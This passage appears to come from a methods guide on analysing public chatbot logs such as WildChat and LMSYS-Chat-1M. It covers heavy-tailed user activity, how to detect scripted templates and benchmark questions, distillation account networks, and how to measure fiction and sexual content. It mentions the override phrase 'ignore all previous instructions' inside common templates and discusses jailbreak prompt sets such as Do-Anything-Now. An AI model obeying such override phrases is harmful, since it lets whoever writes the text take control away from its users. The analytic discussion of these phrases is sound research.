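Researchers often describe very uneven activity with a power law, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α for some constant α. At α = 2.5, there are about 5.7 times as many users with 10 conversations as with 20, and the same ratio holds between 100 and 200. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports that α typically lies between 2 and 3, and that the law usually holds only above some minimum value, x_min.

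Concentration depends strongly on α. If the power law holds for all users, the top fraction P of users supplies about P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the conversations. The top 1 percent would supply 22 percent at α = 2.5 and 66 percent at α = 2.1. For any α between 2 and 3, the variance is also infinite. Heavier users keep appearing as a log grows, so the size-biased mean and the design effect tend to keep rising.

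Taking logarithms turns the power law into log p = constant − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Many researchers therefore plot a histogram on such axes, see a roughly straight line, and fit its slope by least squares, which can give a badly wrong answer. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5, this method estimated α as 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. Maximum likelihood, which finds the α that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49.

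A straight line doesn't prove that the data follow a power law, either. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve). All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They recommend this procedure instead:

1. Estimate x_min and α. For each possible x_min, fit α by maximum likelihood to the values at or above it, then keep the x_min for which the fitted curve is closest to the data. For counts with an x_min of about 6 or more, a good approximation is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / (x_min − ½)), where n is the number of users at or above x_min.
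2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted law and fit each one the same way. If no more than 10 percent of them lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives, such as the log-normal, using a likelihood ratio test, which shows whether one distribution makes the data significantly more probable than another.

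Data that pass the second step are consistent with a power law, but another distribution may fit them equally well. With only 100 values, the test usually failed to reject the power law even when the samples were log-normal or exponential.

One common alternative is a power law with an exponential cutoff, where the probability is proportional to x^−α × e^(−λx). The exponential factor has little effect when x is far below 1/λ but dominates when x is far above it. If 1/λ is 50 days, for example, the factor reduces the power-law value by 10 percent at 5 days, 63 percent at 50 days and 95 percent at 150 days. This distribution still has many more heavy users than a bell curve, but the most extreme ones are much rarer than under a pure power law. Its variance is finite, so the design effect eventually levels off as the log grows.

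The plain power law is the special case with λ = 0, so adding a cutoff can never make the fit worse. To check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, the analyst needs a version of the likelihood ratio test designed for nested distributions.

### Light and heavy users of Copilot and WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson found this shape, a power law with an exponential cutoff, in the number of days on which people used Bing Copilot. Their study covered only 183 days, so the distribution had to fall off by then. Counting active days also differs from counting conversations. A script that sends 2,000 prompts in one day would count as a light user, although Hicke and Tomlinson removed likely bots from their data.

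A simple random sample would have contained very few heavy users, so the researchers drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on 50 days or more, for a total of 11,905. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, so that most of the sample would be new users. The sample is useful for comparing light and heavy users, but it deliberately overrepresents heavy users, so it can't show what share of Copilot's conversations they produce.

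People active on 26 days or more differed from those active on ten or fewer in nearly everything the study measured. They had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each, wrote longer sentences, and brought more professional and creative work. They also appeared to complete more tasks, but that result is weaker because two human reviewers agreed on only 62 percent of a test set. The automatic label also mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task, so a conversation in which the user only said "Hi" could count as incomplete.

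Heavy users stood out from their first conversations, and practice changed people's habits only a little. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four quarters and compared the first with the last. Message complexity rose by 6 to 10 percent, and task completion by 2 percent at most. Over the same months, Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. Heavy users therefore seem to be a different kind of user more than ordinary users at a later stage.

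Hicke and Tomlinson measured how closely WildChat resembles heavy Copilot use by comparing the purposes and subjects of conversations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero when they are identical.

| Copilot users compared with WildChat | Difference in purposes | Difference in subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Light (active 1–10 days) | 0.34 | 0.28 |
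| Heavy (active 26+ days) | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Travel, for example, made up 3.2 percent of light users' Copilot conversations and 1.2 percent of heavy users', compared with 0.6 percent even among light WildChat users. A clear difference remains even between WildChat and heavy Copilot users, so WildChat can't represent either group of Copilot users.

The numbers in the table appear to be Jensen–Shannon distances, which are the square roots of the divergences and keep the same order. The subject shares that Hicke and Tomlinson publish imply divergences of roughly 0.08 for light Copilot users and 0.04 for heavy ones, and the square roots of these are close to the figures in the table.

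Within WildChat, light and heavy users looked much more alike than they did on Copilot. This is probably partly because WildChat can split one person into several users. A heavy user whose conversations arrive from ten addresses becomes ten lighter users, which makes the light group look more like the heavy one. Comparing WildChat as a whole with Copilot avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on linking conversations to people.

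### The 3,099 busiest or most widely shared addresses

Before analyzing WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks. They dropped any address linked to more than three countries, three states or three languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. They chose 161 because it was the highest conversation count shared by at least ten addresses.

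The rules removed 3,099 addresses and about 677,000 conversations, leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses. The removed addresses were 0.17 percent of all addresses but accounted for 21 percent of the log's 3.2 million conversations. They averaged about 219 conversations each, compared with 1.4 for the addresses that remained.

The busiest 0.17 percent of addresses must also hold at least 21 percent of the conversations. Some of the 3,099 addresses may have had few conversations and broken only the rule about countries or languages, and replacing them with busier ones could only raise the total.

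This figure counts addresses, so it doesn't mean that 0.17 percent of people produced a fifth of WildChat. An address that appears in four countries is more likely to belong to a VPN or a company network than to one traveler. An address with conversations in five languages might belong to a university, but it might also belong to one person testing translations. The limit of 161 conversations is even less informative, because a person could exceed it with six conversations a month over the log's almost 29 months, and a script can exceed it in an hour. Hicke and Tomlinson give a single total for all the rules, which doesn't separate shared networks from devoted users and programs.

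The remaining addresses have the opposite problem. From September 2024, the numbers of conversations and addresses both rose in huge spikes that coincided with large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, and the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. Programs that keep changing their addresses would produce this pattern, and a limit on conversations per address wouldn't catch them. Hicke and Tomlinson left the later months out of their main analysis for this reason. The figure of 1.83 million addresses is therefore a poor estimate of how many people used the site.

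### Concentration in other studies

Emotional engagement with ChatGPT is also concentrated in a small share of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran automatic classifiers for signs of emotional engagement, such as pet names, on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users who wrote mostly in English. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy users also triggered some classifiers more than twice as often as a comparison group, so the per-conversation rate for those signs would be higher than the per-user rate.

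Concentration can also vary between models within one log. For each model, Kireyev selected WildChat conversations whose opening prompts had at least a slight score for unsafe content. The GPT-4o set had 14,966 conversations from 10,399 addresses, and 34 percent of the conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once in the set. The GPT-4.1-mini set had 20,690 conversations from 1,017 addresses, and 96 percent came from repeat addresses. Comparing the two models' refusal rates would therefore also mean comparing two very different groups of users.

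A high number of conversations per address doesn't always mean a large loss of precision. The GPT-4.1-mini set averages 20 conversations per address, but grouping them by address widened the confidence interval for the effect of a refusal only from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. The GPT-3.5 set averages three, yet its standard error grew by a factor of 6.55, a design effect of about 43.

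## Detecting scripted prompts and benchmark questions

A script that uses a new address for every prompt looks like many new users, so an analyst has to find it by its text. Most scripts repeat a template, a fixed text into which a program inserts a new recipe, film title or job ad each time. But thousands of people may also paste the same popular prompt from the internet, or ask every new model the same riddle. A search for repeated text finds both kinds of repetition, so the analyst needs other clues, such as timing, to work out whether a program or many people sent the prompts.

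Looser search methods find repetition that stricter ones miss, but they also pick up more prompts that are alike only by chance.

### Identical conversations

The strictest method is to search for conversations that match from beginning to end. A program turns each conversation into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and looks for repeats. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that this step removed 10.3 percent of the conversations in the public WildChat-4.8M file (330,778 of 3,199,860), but only 1.4 percent of those in the first WildChat file.

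Hashing whole conversations misses most repeated prompts, because chatbots usually generate replies with some randomness and answer the same prompt in different words each time. Hashing only the users' messages solves this problem. Ignoring capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces also helps, since changing a single character changes the hash.

Identical text isn't proof of a script. Two strangers who type "hi" may well get the same greeting back. A website can also save one conversation twice, so the analyst should check the times and addresses. If these match too, the log probably contains two copies of one record, but if they differ, a person or a script sent the prompt again.

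### Shared openings

Many scripts put the fixed instructions first and the changing material last, so the next method compares only the beginnings. Hicke and Tomlinson called a WildChat-4.8M conversation templated if at least 100 conversations had exactly the same first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which together made up 39 percent of the log, or about 1.25 million conversations. These were the ten largest:

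| Task in the template | Conversations | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a persona in a group chat for the game Blockman Go | 200,698 | 6.27% |
| Writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 | 4.55% |
| Generating artificial data that shows different styles of thinking | 44,020 | 1.38% |
| Writing Russian articles about films and series | 33,691 | 1.05% |
| Deciding whether a text is a job description | 24,949 | 0.78% |
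| Writing questions and answers in Vietnamese | 21,045 | 0.66% |
| Labeling names and concepts, mainly in financial text | 18,348 | 0.57% |
| Reformatting lists of ingredients | 17,099 | 0.53% |
| Translating recipes from English into French | 15,589 | 0.49% |
| Summarizing job ads | 14,185 | 0.44% |

These ten templates make up 16.7 percent of the log. The other 764 average more than 900 conversations each and contain over half of the templated traffic, so removing a few conspicuous templates by hand would leave most of that traffic in the log.

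In the largest template, the model is an AI named Zexy that should be playful and use emoji. The template appears to come from a bot that passes messages from the group chat to the model. If so, one program sent all 200,698 conversations, but many different players may have written the messages inside them, and nothing in WildChat distinguishes one player from another.

The Midjourney template asks the model to turn a user's idea into a detailed image description. It is the only one of the ten that didn't arrive in intense bursts after September 2024. Many people copying a popular prompt would produce that pattern, although a script running steadily could too.

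Most of the ten templates describe routine tasks that a model has little reason to refuse, so they probably lower the log's refusal rate. If the model never refused a templated conversation but refused 5 percent of the others, the overall rate would be about 3 percent. The templates can also produce false positives in a search for jailbreak attempts. Three of the ten, which account for 72,825 conversations, begin by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. That phrase is common in jailbreak prompts, but in these templates it introduces job ads and film articles.

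A match of 500 characters is rarely an accident, though it can still come from students who paste the same assignment. The method's main weakness is what it misses:

- short templates, where the changing text begins before the 500th character
- templates with a name, date or random number near the start
- scripts that sent fewer than 100 conversations

Hicke and Tomlinson call their definition restrictive and say it probably misses other automated traffic. Removing every templated conversation cut the spikes in WildChat-4.8M's later months by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and users remained abnormally high. The public file leaves out flagged conversations, so the 39 percent figure does not measure how often people or scripts reused templates for sexual or violent text.

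### Scripts that change their address

The bursts of templated prompts came with spikes in the number of addresses, so counting each address once doesn't remove these scripts and can even give them more weight.

The invented log of 5,000 accounts and 10,000 conversations shows how this happens. One script in it sends 2,130 conversations. Suppose the model refuses all of them:

| How the script appears in the log | Apparent users | Per-conversation refusal rate | Per-user refusal rate |
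|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 5,000 | 24.8% | 1.2% |
| A new address each time | 7,129 | 24.8% | 30.7% |

If the script uses a new address for each conversation, it counts as 2,130 users whose requests all fail. The per-user failure rate then rises above the per-conversation rate, because averaging by user gives each heavy user's 30 conversations the weight of one user but still counts each of the script's conversations as a separate user.

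One solution is to treat all conversations that share a template as coming from one source. In this example, that brings the per-user rate back to 1.2 percent. In WildChat, it would work well for a recipe translator, but it would merge everyone who pasted the Midjourney prompt into a single source. Conversations are best grouped this way only when their timing or other details suggest that a program sent them.

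### Shared word sequences

A repeated sequence of words anywhere in a prompt can also indicate a template. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes a filter that removes a conversation if the user's first message contains any seven-word sequence that appears more than 100 times in the collection. Unlike comparing how prompts begin, this method works when the template is short or starts with text that varies.

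The filter removed far more than the 500-character rule did. Before applying the filter, the researchers had deleted exact duplicates, non-English conversations, and everything in WildChat-4.8M that was also in the first WildChat file.

| Log | English conversations before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First WildChat file | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 76% |

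A single common phrase is enough to remove a conversation, however original the rest is, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of these WildChat-4.8M conversations came from scripts. Many people begin a request with the seven words "I want you to act as a". If a programmer pastes code that starts with the usual lines, that conversation could be removed too.

The fixed limit of 100 also makes the filter stricter for larger logs. A hundred appearances is about one per 4,700 conversations in the smaller log but only one per 10,000 in the larger, so an ordinary phrase is more likely to cross the limit there. This explains some of the difference between 36 and 76 percent, though the bursts of templates probably explain much of it too. Setting the limit as a share of conversations would make the two logs easier to compare.

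The researchers wanted clean examples for training imitation users, and losing many genuine conversations does little harm to that training. The loss matters more when measuring a refusal rate, because the filter selectively removes conversations from people who ask a model to "act as" something, and they probably make different requests from other users.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how Ai2 trained a family of open models, gives a stricter rule for finding test questions that had slipped into the training data. Ai2 counted a question as present only if more than half of its tokens (words or pieces of words) lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in the same prompt. A single stock phrase isn't enough for a match unless the question is very short.

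Ai2 also tried matching whole texts and matching by meaning, but found matching word sequences the most useful. Word-sequence matching caught math problems that differed only in their numbers, which whole-text matching would miss. Matching by meaning did not reliably distinguish a reworded question from a different question on the same subject.

Matching word sequences fails when someone rewrites the whole prompt. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) tested matching ten-word sequences on pairs of exam questions, some unrelated and some with the same question in different words. This method detected neither rephrased nor translated questions. It would also miss a script that has a language model reword each prompt before sending it.

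### Embedding clusters

An analyst can find reworded prompts by converting every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a clustering program can group them even when they share few words.

Zheng and colleagues took the user messages from 100,000 randomly chosen English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, leaving out messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. They sorted the rest into 20 clusters using k-means, then had GPT-4 summarize the 100 messages nearest each cluster's center.

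Most of the 20 clusters had an obvious subject, such as programming or business. But the researchers looked at the central messages and found that two clusters contained many messages built on one template. They suspected that somebody had written scripts to submit these in batches. They left a more careful removal of duplicates for later work and warned that the clusters might not reflect what people ask about in general.

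Finding scripts in two of the 20 clusters doesn't establish what share of the log was scripted, because the clusters differ in size and those two may also contain ordinary messages. Other clusters may contain scripts too, since k-means puts every message into one of the 20. A template that made up half a percent of the messages would probably go unnoticed in a cluster on a broad subject such as programming. The length limit would also have excluded any template longer than 1,536 characters.

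Using more clusters makes small templates easier to detect. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of Anthropic Insights, which can sort conversations into thousands of clusters. The system compares Claude's descriptions of conversations rather than the original text, so differences in format and wording matter less. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it identified the correct broad subject with 94 percent accuracy.

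That test measured how well the tool sorts subjects, not how well it recognizes scripts. A cluster of cover letters might come from one program or from thousands of job seekers. Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads to investigate. They warn that the tool groups rare subjects poorly and can't prove that something is absent from a log.

An analyst can reduce these errors by using clusters to find candidates, then searching each cluster for shared word sequences. This search shows whether the prompts have the same wording or only the same subject.

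### Bursts in time

If the log includes timestamps, the analyst can count how often each template or cluster appears per day. A program can send thousands of prompts in an hour and then stop, or keep a steady pace through the night. Nine of the ten largest WildChat-4.8M templates arrived in intense bursts, which makes it much more likely that programs sent them.

Timing can't identify a script that sends only a few prompts a day. It can also wrongly flag real people who ask about the same election on the same evening or the same homework the night before it is due. A burst is stronger evidence of a script when the wording is identical and most of the addresses are new. Timing can't be used on LMSYS-Chat-1M because its public file contains no timestamps.

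Hicke and Tomlinson take a simpler approach and leave out everything from September 2024 on. This avoids most of the bursts without a perfect definition of a template, but it also discards the ordinary conversations of the last eleven months and keeps the Midjourney prompts sent before the cutoff. It also rules out studying GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o together account for 90 percent of the log.

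Hicke and Tomlinson's main analysis still included some templated conversations, but removing them did not significantly change the reported trends in matters such as message length and the kinds of task people brought. A refusal rate could change more, because a template that always gets a refusal can add thousands of refusals to the count.

### Questions people use to test models

People also repeat prompts without a script when they test a model. They paste exam questions and riddles to see how clever it is, or moral dilemmas and personality questions to see what it is like. We can call this benchmark probing, and it is probably common in the public logs. Zheng and colleagues say that most visitors to the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Tamkin and colleagues found that LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more explicit tests of a model's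 abilities and limits than WildChat or Claude.ai's traffic.

Part of LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, so its operators have studied repeated prompts. In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues compared the embeddings of prompts from 355,575 of these contests between May and December 2024. They counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical, a threshold they chose by reading pairs of prompts. On a typical day, about 75 percent of prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day.

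The duplicates had three main sources:

- **Greetings.** Versions of "hi" in various languages made up 2.1 percent of all prompts.
- **Test questions.** Users had learned that many models failed to count the r's in "strawberry" or to say whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger.
- **Repeats by one user.** Many people sent the same prompt several times in a day to see how different pairs of models answered it.

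Test questions came in waves. In the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of new prompts fell sharply, and many of the most common prompts were versions of the strawberry question. A model's first weeks in a log may therefore contain unusually many tests, which could skew comparisons with older models.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared each prompt with all earlier prompts, including those from the same day. They give 65 percent both as the share of prompts seen before and as the share that were unique, but only the second fits their other figures. If 65 percent were unique and one user's own repeats made up 60 percent of the rest, removing those repeats would raise the unique share to about 82 percent, close to the 80 percent they report.

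Chatbot Arena limits how much the most common prompts affect its rankings. According to *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024), the site kept only 25 occurrences of each prompt in the most frequent 0.1 percent, a group of about 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings. This removed 8.6 percent of the votes. The limit works well for "hello", which people nearly always type the same way, but it would have less effect on a riddle that people phrase in dozens of ways, since each version might occur fewer than 25 times.

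Chatbot Arena's published data contains less repetition than the prompts the site receives because the operators remove duplicates before publishing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the site's rankings, avoided this problem by using 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent directly to the researchers' own models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates eliminated an average of 20.14 percent of these prompts, with a high of 26.5 percent in March.

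The same prompts also returned from month to month. Of the prompts sent in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again unchanged in January. When the researchers also counted prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95, the figure rose to 9 percent. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the 0.7 that Dunlap and colleagues used, because the two studies used embedding models with different similarity scales.

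How much test questions affect a study of values depends on how the study selects conversations. "Values in the Wild" kept only subjective conversations, which should exclude most exam questions and letter-counting riddles but not moral dilemmas or personality questions. If a hundred hobbyists ask Claude about the trolley problem, the study might record the same rare ethical value a hundred times, although nobody had a real decision to make. Most values in the study are so rare that a hundred tests could supply most of the evidence for one of them.

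Counting each user once wouldn't help, because a hundred different people asked the question. The analyst has to group the conversations by question instead. The replies are still genuine and show how the model answers when people test it, but they aren't evidence of how often ethical dilemmas come up in ordinary use.

### Checking a log against known benchmarks

Some test questions come from published benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Zheng and colleagues warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M might contain questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. They worried that a model trained on the conversations would score too well on these tests because it had already seen the questions.

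*Tulu 3* put numbers on this concern. Using the eight-token rule, Ai2 measured what share of each benchmark's questions also appeared in LMSYS-Chat-1M:

| Benchmark | Contents | Share found in LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school math problems | 8.9% |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common false beliefs | 9.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 9.4% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions | 10.3% |
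| HumanEval | programming problems | 17.7% |
| AlpacaEval | general instructions | 46.5% |
| JailbreakTrigger | jailbreak prompts | 75.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now | jailbreak prompts | 90.3% |

In WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, only the two sets of jailbreak prompts exceeded 5 percent, with 9.0 percent of JailbreakTrigger and 54.0 percent of Do-Anything-Now.

These figures are shares of the benchmarks, so they can be large even when benchmark questions make up a tiny part of a log. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 17.7 percent is 29 of them. If each appeared once, they would make up 0.003 percent of the million conversations. Dunlap and colleagues found that less than 1 percent of Chatbot Arena's prompts appeared in popular benchmarks.

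Ai2 removed 5.4 percent of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations from its training data to keep out jailbreak prompts that appear in its safety tests. That share is large enough to affect an estimate of how often GPT-4 refuses requests, because people paste these prompts to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

The overlaps with Do-Anything-Now and MMLU have different explanations. Someone who pastes an MMLU question has probably taken it from the benchmark or a page that reproduces it. Researchers collected the Do-Anything-Now prompts from the internet after people had started using them. Do-Anything-Now and the log therefore share a source, and a match doesn't mean that the user was running a safety test.

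Checks against benchmarks will miss many of the questions that matter most for a study of values. The usual list covers exams, programming problems and harmful requests but not moral dilemmas or personality questionnaires, so an analyst who wants to find those has to assemble a separate list. Even then, Ai2's rule can never match an item with fewer than eight tokens, and questionnaire items are often that short. Comparing whole messages or embeddings and then reading the matches works better for these items.

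### Automated accounts in company logs

Companies can link scripted prompts to accounts, but people who run scripts can open many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, the same plans that "Values in the Wild" later sampled. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

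No single keyword request broke Anthropic's rules, so the pattern was visible only across accounts. Several attempts used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but clustering by meaning grouped them. Staff examined the accounts before concluding that they were coordinated. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts or conversations were involved.

The published summaries of Claude's traffic are only partly protected against such networks. Their minimum number of accounts per category would remove many scripts that run from a single account, but a network with many accounts would meet the minimum and could appear as a popular use of Claude.

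Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an idea of how large these networks can be. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to one company, MiniMax.

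These accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic human user could also reach, so a limit on conversations per account would have trouble separating them from real heavy users. Anthropic says variations of one prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, so counting each account once would still leave hundreds of copies. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. Removing all of its accounts would remove those customers' requests too.

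Automated traffic can also move suddenly between models. When Anthropic released a model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a log included this traffic, a comparison of the old and new models would partly measure the change in who used each one.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of all Claude traffic the 16 million exchanges represent. The campaigns show how much automated traffic a company's systems can receive, but they may have had little or no effect on Anthropic's studies of values. Those studies draw on conversations from the Claude.ai website, while the networks Anthropic describes spread their requests across its API and other companies' cloud platforms.

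## Measuring the share of role-play, fiction and sexual content

Some repetition remains in a log after scripted traffic is removed, because some people type nearly the same request hundreds or thousands of times themselves. In WildChat, many of these requests are for fiction, some of it sexual. An analyst needs a reliable way to recognize conversations containing fiction or sexual content before measuring how much these users affect the log.

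### Three ways to label conversations

The simplest method is a keyword search. *AI Fiction in the Wild* searched the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", and found 200,334 matches, or 35 percent. A language model then labeled 195,271 conversations as fiction, or 34 percent. The totals were close, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. The keyword search included programmers' requests for scripts and missed stories requested in other words, and these errors happened to cancel out.

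WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both include results from moderation classifiers, which are another way to measure sexual content. These classifiers don't detect fiction in general, and they miss a lot. Zheng and colleagues built a test mostly from toxic messages that one version of OpenAI's classifier had failed to flag. The next version scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test used deliberately hard cases, so it doesn't show what share of all sexual messages the classifier misses. But in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) also found many explicit prompts in the part of WildChat that is supposed to exclude flagged conversations.

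Most recent studies use a language model as a judge, giving it a definition and asking whether each conversation fits. For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, OpenAI's o4-mini read the first three exchanges of each conversation. The researchers then labeled 300 random conversations by hand and compared the results:

| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement between the human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
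| Fan fiction | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that were right, and recall is the share of the real cases that the model labeled positive. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between readers, and is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

Precision and recall can be used to correct a measured share. The number of correct labels equals both the labeled total times precision and the true total times recall, so:

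true share = labeled share × precision / recall

The model labeled 57,724 conversations as explicit, or 10 percent. Multiplying by the precision (0.84) and dividing by the recall (0.69) raises the estimate to about 12 percent. The same correction raises fiction only from 34 to 35 percent. The figure for explicit content is rough, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about 35 explicit conversations, so the recall could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

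Heavy users make these checks harder to interpret. If one person sends the same prompt two thousand times and the model misreads it, the mistake is repeated each time. Deshmukh and colleagues checked their explicit labels on 100 prompts, with at most one from each address, and found a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97. Those figures measure how well the model labels prompts from a typical address, but the published share counts every prompt, so it depends more on how well the model labels prompts from the heaviest addresses.

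Some checks measure only precision. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label WildChat conversations by task and sensitive topic. They read 20 positive examples of each label and found average accuracies of 89 percent for tasks and 87 percent for topics. They didn't check how many cases GPT-4 missed, so their results can't be used for the correction above.

The measured share depends as much on the definition of sexual content as on the classifier. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a moderation system on existing datasets, found that the verdict on borderline erotica can change with the policy the judge applies. It can also depend on whether the judge looks at the request or the reply. If a user asks for erotica and the model declines, the request is sexual but the reply isn't. *AI Fiction in the Wild* told its judge to count such conversations as explicit,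 which is the better choice for studying refusals because a count based on replies would leave out the refused requests.

### From 34 percent of conversations to 7 percent of users

*AI Fiction in the Wild* defines fiction broadly, including original stories, scripts, role-play, fan fiction, erotica and "what if" questions. About half of the fiction conversations were fan fiction, and 27 percent were explicit. About 90 percent of all explicit conversations in the log were fiction.

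Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. The study's 10,082 estimated users appear to be only those who asked for fiction, since the whole first release has 204,736 addresses. Two percent of them is about 200 people, who averaged more than 770 fiction conversations each, while the other fiction users averaged fewer than four. If those 200 people had only fiction conversations, removing them would cut fiction's share of the English log from 34 percent to about 9 percent or less.

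When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34 to 7.1 percent. If they chose each user's conversation at random, 7.1 percent estimates the average share of fiction per user, because someone who asks for fiction in a third of their conversations has a one-in-three chance of contributing a fiction conversation.

The gap of about 27 percentage points equals Cov(n, p) / mean(n), where n is a user's number of conversations and p is the share of them that involve fiction. A simplified case shows how strong the relationship has to be. Suppose English-speaking users average five conversations, as WildChat's addresses do overall, and each user asks either only for fiction or never for it:

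- The 7.1 percent who want fiction must average 24 conversations each to produce 34 percent of the total.
- Everyone else averages about 3.6.
- The mean of n × p is 0.071 × 24, or about 1.70, and the product of the means is 5 × 0.071, or about 0.36.
- The covariance is therefore about 1.34. Dividing it by 5 gives 0.27, which is the gap.

Fiction users in this example are nearly seven times as active as everyone else. Real users mix fiction with other requests, but fiction must still be much more common among the most active users.

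Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same effect two years earlier with a different judge. In a random sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, story generation was the most common task. In a sample of 5,000 that had only one conversation per address and excluded conversations with similar openings, explanations were most common, and story generation fell behind information retrieval, code generation and text editing. The teams weren't independent, since Maria Antoniak worked on both studies.

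Neither result gives a per-user rate for explicit content. If the explicit share fell by the same factor as fiction, it would drop from 10 percent to about 2 percent. The drop might be larger or smaller, depending on how many of the 200 heaviest users wrote erotica.

### People who request one story for months

The most prolific fiction user in WildChat returned thousands of times over several months to one fan story, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, in which a character unexpectedly goes into labor. The prompt often stopped in the middle of a line of dialogue so that the model would continue the scene. *AI Fiction in the Wild* calls such users "infinite story demanders". It calls another group "story cyclers", who work on one story for a while and then move to another. One story cycler had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, most of them within a few weeks,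 and once asked for the same time-travel story 13 times in a row.

Repetition was common among other users too. The study grouped similar opening prompts and calculated each user's repetition rate as one minus the ratio of groups to conversations. Someone with 100 conversations in 15 groups would have a rate of 85 percent. The rate averaged 42 percent among users with at least two fiction conversations, 69 percent among the most active 2 percent of them, and 85 percent among the ten most active users.

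Part of this increase comes from the measure itself. A user with two conversations can't score above 50 percent, while a user with a thousand can reach 99.9 percent. The ten heaviest users still repeat themselves a great deal, but the figures exaggerate how much they differ from light users.

It is uncertain why people repeat prompts. They may dislike the first answer, or they may enjoy reading many versions of a favorite story. The *Doki Doki* user often restarted with the same prompt and eventually pasted part of a reply into a longer prompt, apparently after getting a version worth continuing.

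Opening a new chat for each attempt greatly increases these users' weight in a log. Deshmukh and colleagues linked edited story prompts to their earlier versions, and 94.2 percent of the earlier versions were in a different conversation.

One person can also change which fictional worlds seem popular. *Doki Doki Literature Club!* appears in 22,381 conversations, or 11.5 percent of the fiction, more than four times as many as the next most common world. If each user is limited to one conversation, it drops far down the list, and *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* join the most common worlds.

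*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) filtered out a prolific user by removing every conversation that mentions one of the game's four main characters, Natsuki, Sayori, Monika and Yuri. This works even if the user changes address, but it also removes other fans' conversations about the game and unrelated ones, such as a request for help with an email to a colleague named Monika.

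### What moderation classifiers flag

Most of what moderation classifiers flag in the public logs is sexual. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that sexual content accounts for 88.5 percent of flagged user turns. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's classifier flagged 54,427 of the million conversations, and Zheng and colleagues list the reasons:

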